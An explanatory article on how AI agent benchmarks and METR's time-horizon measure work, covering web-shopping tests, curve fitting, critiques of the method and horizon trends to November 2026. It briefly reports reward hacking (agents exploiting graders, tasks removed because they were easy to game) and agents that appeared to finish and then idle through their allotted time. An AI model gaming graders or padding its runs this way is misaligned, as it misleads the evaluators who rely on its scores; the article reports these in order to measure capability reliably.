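# Long tasks and web navigation: what frontier AI agents can do and how the claims are tested

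## What an agent test consists of, and four meanings of "long"

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions with tools, seeing the results and acting again. The tools may be a web browser, a command line, an email account or anything else that software can operate. Agents write and fix programs, fill in spreadsheets, look things up and shop online. Their developers report that the newest agents finish work that would take a skilled person days, run unsupervised for hours, and navigate websites built for people.

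Most of the evidence for such claims comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare many agents. An agent changes things as it works, so testers need an environment for it to act in, a rule for when to stop it, and a way to determine what it did. Each of these choices affects the published score. Claims about "long" tasks are also hard to interpret because "long" has at least four meanings, and a run can be long in one sense and short in another.

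### A shopping task, step by step

Suppose the instruction is to find a pack of men's short-sleeved T-shirts, machine washable, in size XX-large, for less than $160, and put it in the basket. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training agents, shows the first turn of a very similar task in WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million product offers taken from Amazon. The model receives text containing the instruction, a description of the current page (an empty search page) and the available actions (typing a query or clicking the search button). It writes a few lines of reasoning and then one action, a search query that includes the size, fabric care and price limit.

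A language model only produces output, so a harness has to carry out its actions. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop of actions. It reads the model's output, runs the search and sends back the results page. The model then picks a product, and the harness returns that product's page. Under the WebShop instructions in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), the model must then click each required option, such as colour and size, before buying, with exactly one action per turn.

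The harness also determines how a web page is presented to the model. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website and can present each page as raw code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's links, buttons and text fields. Every element in the outline has a number. To put the shirts in the basket, the model writes "click" and the number of the "Add to Cart" button, which is 1582 in the paper's example. The harness clicks the button, the shop's database records the item, and the harness returns the updated page. The model then reports that it has finished.

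That announcement proves little, so a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, inspects the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), a test with four simulated electronics shops, counts the task as complete only if the basket holds every offer on a list of expected offers and nothing else.

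WebShop, where a task ends with a purchase, gives partial credit. In the form that *AutoGuide* (2024) sets out, the score for a run is:

score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

If the T-shirt instruction contains three attributes and two options, the denominator is six. An agent that gets everything right except the size earns five sixths, or 0.83. Under WebMall's rule, the same mistake would earn zero. The instructions require a price below the limit, but the formula also accepts a price equal to it, so an agent that chooses a pack at exactly $160 breaks the instruction and still earns full marks.

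### The six parts of a test

The shopping example contains a task, an environment (the computer, website or simulation in which the agent acts), a harness, a budget, a grader, and a calculation that turns runs into a score. A run, also called a trial or an episode, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The same six parts appear in tests unrelated to shopping, such as *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how much faster an agent can make existing software.

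| Part | WebMall | Accelerate Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Find products across shops; for some tasks, add them to the basket or check out | Speed up an application without breaking it |
| Environment | Four simulated shops | An isolated container with four or eight processor cores |
| Harness | AgentLab, with page outlines, screenshots or both | Claude Code for nine of the twelve agents; others for the rest |
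| Budget | 50 steps | Eight hours |
| Grader | Comparison with a list of expected offers | A program that checks correctness and measures speed |
| Calculation | Share of tasks with an exact match | Correctness and speed-up from one run per agent and task |

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a slightly different list of six parts: task, model, harness, workspace, outcome and verification. This list describes a piece of delegated work. A published score also needs a budget and a calculation, the two parts readers are least likely to ask about.

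A budget is the limit on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps, time, money or attempts. It can change what an agent does as well as when it stops. The WebShop instructions quoted above allow 60 steps and tell the agent to buy the closest available product if it is about to run out. That is good advice if the grader gives partial credit, but the purchase would earn nothing if the grader requires an exact match.

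Choosing a test environment means trading realism against repeatability. A live-web test uses real public sites, but these block automated visitors and change from day to day, so two agents tested a month apart would face different tasks. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues chose a sandboxed web test, which uses private copies of sites that can be reset to the same starting state.

Anthropic states that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model working together. A score listed with only the model's name therefore omits part of what was tested.

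The method of calculation can change a result substantially. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs at some task has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs, and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Testers also have to decide which runs to count. *Accelerate Bench* leaves out runs that an outside service failure interrupted, but keeps and grades those in which the agent itself used up the machine's memory. That seems right, though the rule appears only in an appendix.

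### Four meanings of "long"

Human completion time is how long a skilled person needs for a task, so it can be measured without running an agent. Zhou and colleagues had five computer science students do 170 of the WebArena tasks, which took an average of 110 seconds each. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals to attempt much harder software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses these times to calculate an agent's 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

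METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that that figure is not the length of time an agent can work alone, although people often read it that way. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them side by side. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

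A task can also be long because it requires many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions it requires in sequence. A conference slide from Andon Labs, a company that builds agent tests, puts customer-service tests at around 10 turns, computer-use tests at around 30, typical programming tests at 75 and the company's own simulated vending business at 2,000 (AI Engineer, 2026).

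Such counts are hard to compare because a "turn" is not a standard unit. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models through a simulated year of online shopkeeping. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1,023 tool calls and Kimi K2.6 averaged 1,087, but Opus grouped its calls into 432 turns and Kimi spread them over 1,017. Mistakes also add steps. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested one Google model on the same desktop tasks at low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before acting. The model took 56 steps per task at the low setting and 32.5 at the medium one, partly because at the low setting it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

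Running time is the real time that elapses during a run. Aggarwal and colleagues measure it from when the agent gets its instruction until it finishes or hits a limit, leaving out preparation and grading. They also separate the time the agent uses from the time the environment takes to respond. Runs can be much shorter than their time limits. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of work on the software that runs AI models, has a limit of 210 minutes, but the average task took 43 minutes.

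An agent that runs for a long time has not necessarily done much work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) told agents to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. When the requested time grew sixteenfold, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times as long on the same task, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only about twice as long. Some of Astra's running time was spent waiting. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. A report that an agent "ran for ten hours" should therefore include at least some description of what the agent was doing late in the run.

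Simulated time is the time on a clock inside the environment. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the working day lasts 600 simulated minutes. Checking a balance takes 10 of them and opening a store takes 60, however quickly the computer does either, and the agent can skip to the next morning at any time. Every model that stays solvent therefore runs for the same simulated year, but the number of turns varies. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns to finish the year, and Opus 4.7 took 432.

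One early test shows how these meanings differ. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine and capped each run at 2,000 messages. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. Most runs took five to ten real hours, and the one that went furthest, by OpenAI's o3-mini, reached day 222. A person who did the same job through a chat window for five hours reached day 67. The o3-mini run could accurately be described as 2,000 messages, several hours of computing or seven months in business. None of these is its human completion time, which the experiment did not measure because the person worked for a fixed period. Running a vending machine for seven months also takes far less than seven months of labour.

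A model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, is separate from all four meanings, and a large window does not make a task long. Chen and colleagues complain that the literature mixes up long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, though each can occur without the others. Most *Vending-Bench* runs, for example, used around 25 million tokens, but the model could read only the latest 30,000 at any moment. (The larger figure presumably counts much of the same text many times, because the harness feeds recent history back in at every step.) Fan and colleagues gave each model a window of 128,000 tokens. When the record of a run reached 120,000, the harness deleted the oldest exchanges until it had freed about half the space, and the agent could keep deleted information only if it had saved it in a store of at most 20 notes. With a harness of this kind, a model can work through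 a task many times longer than its window.

### Who publishes the results

Many of the best-known scores come from the reports that companies publish when they release a model. These scores are self-reported, meaning that the organisation that built the system also scored it. Agent vendors, which sell a harness combined with a model that may be another company's, also publish scores, and these measure the harness and model together. A self-reported score can be correct, but the party with most to gain from it chose the harness and the budget. Harnesses differ drastically across the field, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out for computer-use tests, and so do the machine set-ups and even the implementations of the tests.

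Academic groups build many of the tests and publish results with them. *WebArena* and *cua-speedrun* come from Carnegie Mellon University, and *WebMall* comes from the University of Mannheim. Money limits how much testing these groups can do. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on one set of long computer-use tasks at about $4,000.

The categories overlap. Alibaba's Qwen team created *E-Commerce Bench* with academic co-authors, and its ranking includes Alibaba's own models. The team has released the code, so others can repeat the test.

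Independent evaluators measure models they did not build. METR uses a small practice set to choose a harness, launches six runs per task on a larger set, and then has people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or environment instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also collects other organisations' results. The figures on its *Vending-Bench 2* page come from the public leaderboard for Andon Labs' test, and those on its *METR Time Horizons* page come directly from METR, so a time horizon that appears on both METR's and Epoch AI's sites is a single measurement.

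## How the time horizon is calculated

METR's 50% time horizon expresses an agent's successes and failures as a number of minutes or hours. The calculation uses a set of tasks, the time skilled people take on each one, and the agent's results on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but still calculates the horizon the same way.

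### Choosing the tasks

The original set had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, METR's main collection, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The remaining 66 are single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these "software atomic actions" to measure early models such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer.

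One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades about 30 times by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. A program scores every task.

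Many tasks belong to families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). No task takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This problem has grown as models have improved. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

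### Timing skilled people

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline. The people who attempt HCAST tasks are professionals in the relevant fields, and METR's pool has about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents and may use the web but not AI assistants. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. For the original set, about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes.

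A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the ordinary mean is about 3.7 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. Times on a single task tend to include a few very long ones, which affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts agents' success better.

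A fourth person who gave up after six hours would not change the result, because METR leaves out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed because they lacked expertise in that subject, got bored or were interrupted, and that these reasons don't apply to an agent. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or quit, since they could then move on to a task that was likely to pay better.

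These are fair reasons, but the paper acknowledges that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed. As a check, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people who attempted the tasks. It was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and it is not directly comparable with an agent's horizon.

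Unfamiliarity, by contrast, lengthens the times. In a small comparison on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an everyday job.

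METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time on overhead (reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer).

METR uses different rules for the other two sources. People working on RE-Bench had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates all its tasks at eight hours. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. For the tasks that take seconds, METR timed its employees with a web application that stops the clock when they choose an answer, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds.

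Where METR has no usable human time for a task, its researchers estimate one, for instance from informal trial runs or similar tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of tasks in the current suite have estimated times. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and these long tasks matter most for the newest agents. The estimates can be visibly wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of their task and 10 hours for the hard version.

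### Running the agents

The harness that METR picks on its small practice set may be a general one, such as ReAct or Triframe, or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. At this stage METR also fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Because the practice tasks are separate from the larger test set, METR does not tune the harness on the tasks that count. Each of the six runs per task then has a limit on tokens and time. (The 2025 paper used about eight runs.)

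Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish, since an agent that ran out would look less capable than it is.

The next step needs every run to be marked as a success or a failure. Many tasks already give one of these results, but some give a graded score, such as one for how fast a program runs. METR counts a graded score as a success only if it reaches the level set for people. A run that gets most of the way there counts as a failure, so progress on the hardest tasks can be missing from the results for a while.

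### From successes to a horizon

METR now has, for each agent, a success rate on every task and a human completion time for every task. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to predict the first from the second:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human completion time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, an increase from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as one from 10 to 20 hours. The fitted h and β are the values that make the agent's observed results most probable, taking the family weights into account.

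Suppose the fit gives an agent a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length (about 0.87 in METR's formula, which uses natural logarithms instead of base-2). A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%.

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
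| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which reduces the 50% horizon of 120 minutes to an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

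To see how much the result depends on chance, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of artificial data sets. It makes each one by drawing at random from the task families, then from the tasks within them, then from the runs on each task. The spread of the resulting horizons gives a confidence interval. METR also plots the logarithms of many agents' horizons against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to them. The slope of that line gives the horizon's doubling time.

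A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent reliably completes half of them or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the reality is somewhere in between. It found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across agents. When one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks.

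### Why 80% is shaky and 99% is missing

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, without a separate fit. As METR pointed out in January 2026, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose the agent in the example improves only on long tasks. The best-fitting curve might then have a horizon of 140 minutes and a gentler slope of 0.5. The agent's 80% horizon would fall from 24 minutes to about 20, even though it had not become worse at any task.

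Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss's statistical model allows tasks of equal length to vary in difficulty. Alexander Barry, a statistician who has worked on the horizon calculation for METR, objects to this type of model because, if one number represents all the variation in difficulty, it also absorbs the large errors in METR's estimated task lengths. The alternative curves Barry later tried for METR mostly gave longer 80% horizons. The 80% figure deserves less trust than the 50% one because alternative estimates fall both above and below it.

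Many users would care more about the length of task an agent can do 99% of the time. In the worked example, the formula puts that length at about 36 seconds. METR has almost no tasks of that length, because the atomic actions end at 30 seconds and HCAST starts at around a minute. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that these are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a mistake, no agent could score above 98%. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other.

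### What the number does not mean

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a professional's day of work: its human times are for people new to the project, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues checked their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or coordination in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have at least 9. On HCAST tasks of equal length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly eight percentage points.

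Time horizons vary by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in March 2025, horizons for operating computers and websites were about 50 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. It suggests poor tools as one reason, since many failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks.

Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty in some domains. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer-use tasks, 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people find easy. Agents needed more steps for tasks that take people longer. Their failures on the easy tasks had more to do with seeing and operating the screen, which a horizon in minutes would not capture well.

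### METR's own check of its assumptions

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then examined the other assumptions in a note for METR, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example because it had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

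The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Barry changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the agent succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The suite has too few very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

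Barry also tested whether the public tasks inflated the scores. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of the remaining RE-Bench tasks, and a model could have seen these in training. Leaving out the public tasks usually changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem generally.

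The errors in the human times worried Barry most. Using tasks that several people had completed, the note estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For times that researchers estimated, the factor is four. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times were too high. An agent that succeeds at them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

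Nobody can remove these errors from the data directly, so Barry estimated their effect with a method called SIMEX. It adds increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, tracks how the horizon changes, and extends that trend backwards to the point where there would be no error. With METR's usual curve, this cut the Opus 4.6 horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. Extending a trend beyond the data is risky, and Barry could not rule out any correction from zero to 60% for frontier models. A simpler test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

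Most of these changes lower the estimates for the newest models, but the estimates generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks contributes more uncertainty than the choice of statistics.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve. They let the curve rise or stay level but never fall, and required it to have the same shape for every model.

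They fitted this curve in two ways. The simpler version changes only the line in METR's formula. The fuller version draws on item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability from the same set of answers. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on human time and partly on the task and its family. It also accounts for the fact that repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together.

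Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not settle why difficulty stays nearly flat in that stretch. The overhead that METR saw in its recordings may be part of the reason. If someone spends half of a ten-minute task reading instructions, the total time is a poor measure of how hard the work was.

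To check that the bend was real, they split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on twelve measures and compared them with those from the version of METR's formula that had done best in Barry's tests, in which all models share one slope. Both new versions did better on all twelve. Much of the improvement came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's published confidence intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding changes the estimated horizons of older models more than those of recent ones.

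Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

METR had already written in January 2026 that a spline would be better than its two-number curve, but that it had wanted a method people could easily understand and had treated the 80% horizon as an afterthought. In March, Barry fitted a separate spline to each model and found that the splines predicted new results less well than the shared-slope formula. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fitting was the problem, since the shape of their shared curve can be estimated from all 26 models at once. They warn that the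 relationship could bend again beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks yet to test it.

### If the human times are wrong

METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exactly known. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the calculation without that assumption. It takes into account that some times come from very few people, others are estimates, and many attempts failed.

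The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Including the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons would shift most, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, if METR's timed workers were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ from one another.

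The trend holds up much better than individual horizons because only the ratio of a task's length to the horizon matters in the formula. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double too. An agent's horizon would go from two hours to four and its successor's from four to eight, so the successor would still be one doubling ahead. Kwa and colleagues (2025) similarly trusted the trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models together.

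An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the necessary records.

METR says it leaves out failed attempts because many of them reflect boredom or the payment scheme. That concern also applies to the 28–47% increase. An analysis that counts every failure as evidence of difficulty will overcorrect if many people abandoned tasks for better-paid ones. Barry's adjustment for errors in task length changes the estimate in the opposite direction, and the March note did not attempt to include failures. A reported horizon of ten hours could therefore be several hours too high or too low. That range does not account for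 differences between the tasks and real work.

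## What the time horizon shows, from 2019 to November 2026

METR estimates that GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds. In results published on 20 November 2026, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially throughout this period, and faster since about 2024, but the individual estimates have become less certain.

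### From two seconds to two hours

METR puts the time horizon of GPT-3 (May 2020) at nine seconds and that of GPT-3.5 (March 2022) at 36 seconds. GPT-4 (March 2023) reached 5.4 minutes in METR's first set of measurements, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 56 minutes (28 to 94) in early 2025.

At about that time, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) presented the measure to the public. It noted that models could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, even though their capabilities were clearly rising fast. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

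GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from a little over one hour to 4.7 hours. That is about 4,100 times GPT-2's horizon, or 12 doublings in six and a half years, an average of one every six and a half months. METR fitted a line to the whole period and found a doubling time of 196 days (162 to 223), close to the "around seven months" it first announced in March 2025.

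METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the exponential pattern comes entirely from the data. Nguyen and Fithian point this out and don't dispute the pattern. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date, to the models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. A curve that eventually levels off is harder to test, because its early part looks just like an exponential and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

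Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Greenblatt still saw some acceleration, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

### How a new set of tasks changed the trend

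In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that METR removed or rewrote tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their graders had errors, or agents could easily get a high score without doing the work. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It remeasured 14 of its 33 models and left out the rest, some because their makers had withdrawn them and others because they had never been near the frontier.

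The table gives some of the old and new horizons, with confidence intervals in brackets. All the figures predate METR's correction of March 2026.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | +29% |
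| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend line became steeper. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's, a doubling every 6.2 months. On the new suite, it was 61 times as long, a doubling every 4.9 months. METR tested the same models on both suites but had changed the tasks and the software that ran them. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days (4.3 months) on the new one.

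METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it has no strict rule for choosing them. It notes that 131 days lies inside the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only weakly reassuring, because the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

The change of software from Vivaria to Inspect mattered less. When METR reran the original tasks with Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. But METR also ran three models on the new suite with both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same with either one. Sonnet 4.5's two results on the original tasks differ by a third, and a gap of that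 size between two models' horizons is too small to show that one model is better.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones had become necessary.

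Time Horizon 1.1 partly addressed this by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the extra tasks, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, compared with six of the 14 in the original suite.

The improvement lasted about three weeks. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 14.5 hours, which the 3 March correction reduced to about 12. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

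Cotra's count of the longest tasks shows why the interval was so wide. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Some of the randomly redrawn data sets behind METR's intervals will omit a few of those five, leaving very little data to limit the horizon estimate. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the tasks METR tested.

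The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. The data were therefore compatible with a model barely better than Opus 4.5 and with one more than a year ahead of it. The estimates for the two models are too uncertain to establish a trend, though taken at face value, the rise from about five hours to 12 in the two and a half months between releases would mean a doubling every two months.

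On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The suite could show that the model was beyond its range, but not how far. METR published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and Mythos Preview remained the latest point on the chart until November.

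The problem surprised METR's own staff. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, but doubted that the evaluation team could build tasks hard enough to test that guess.

### The November 2026 update

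The update by Kinniment and colleagues gathers evidence, including the time horizon, on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR's new suite, TH2, adds harder tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended.

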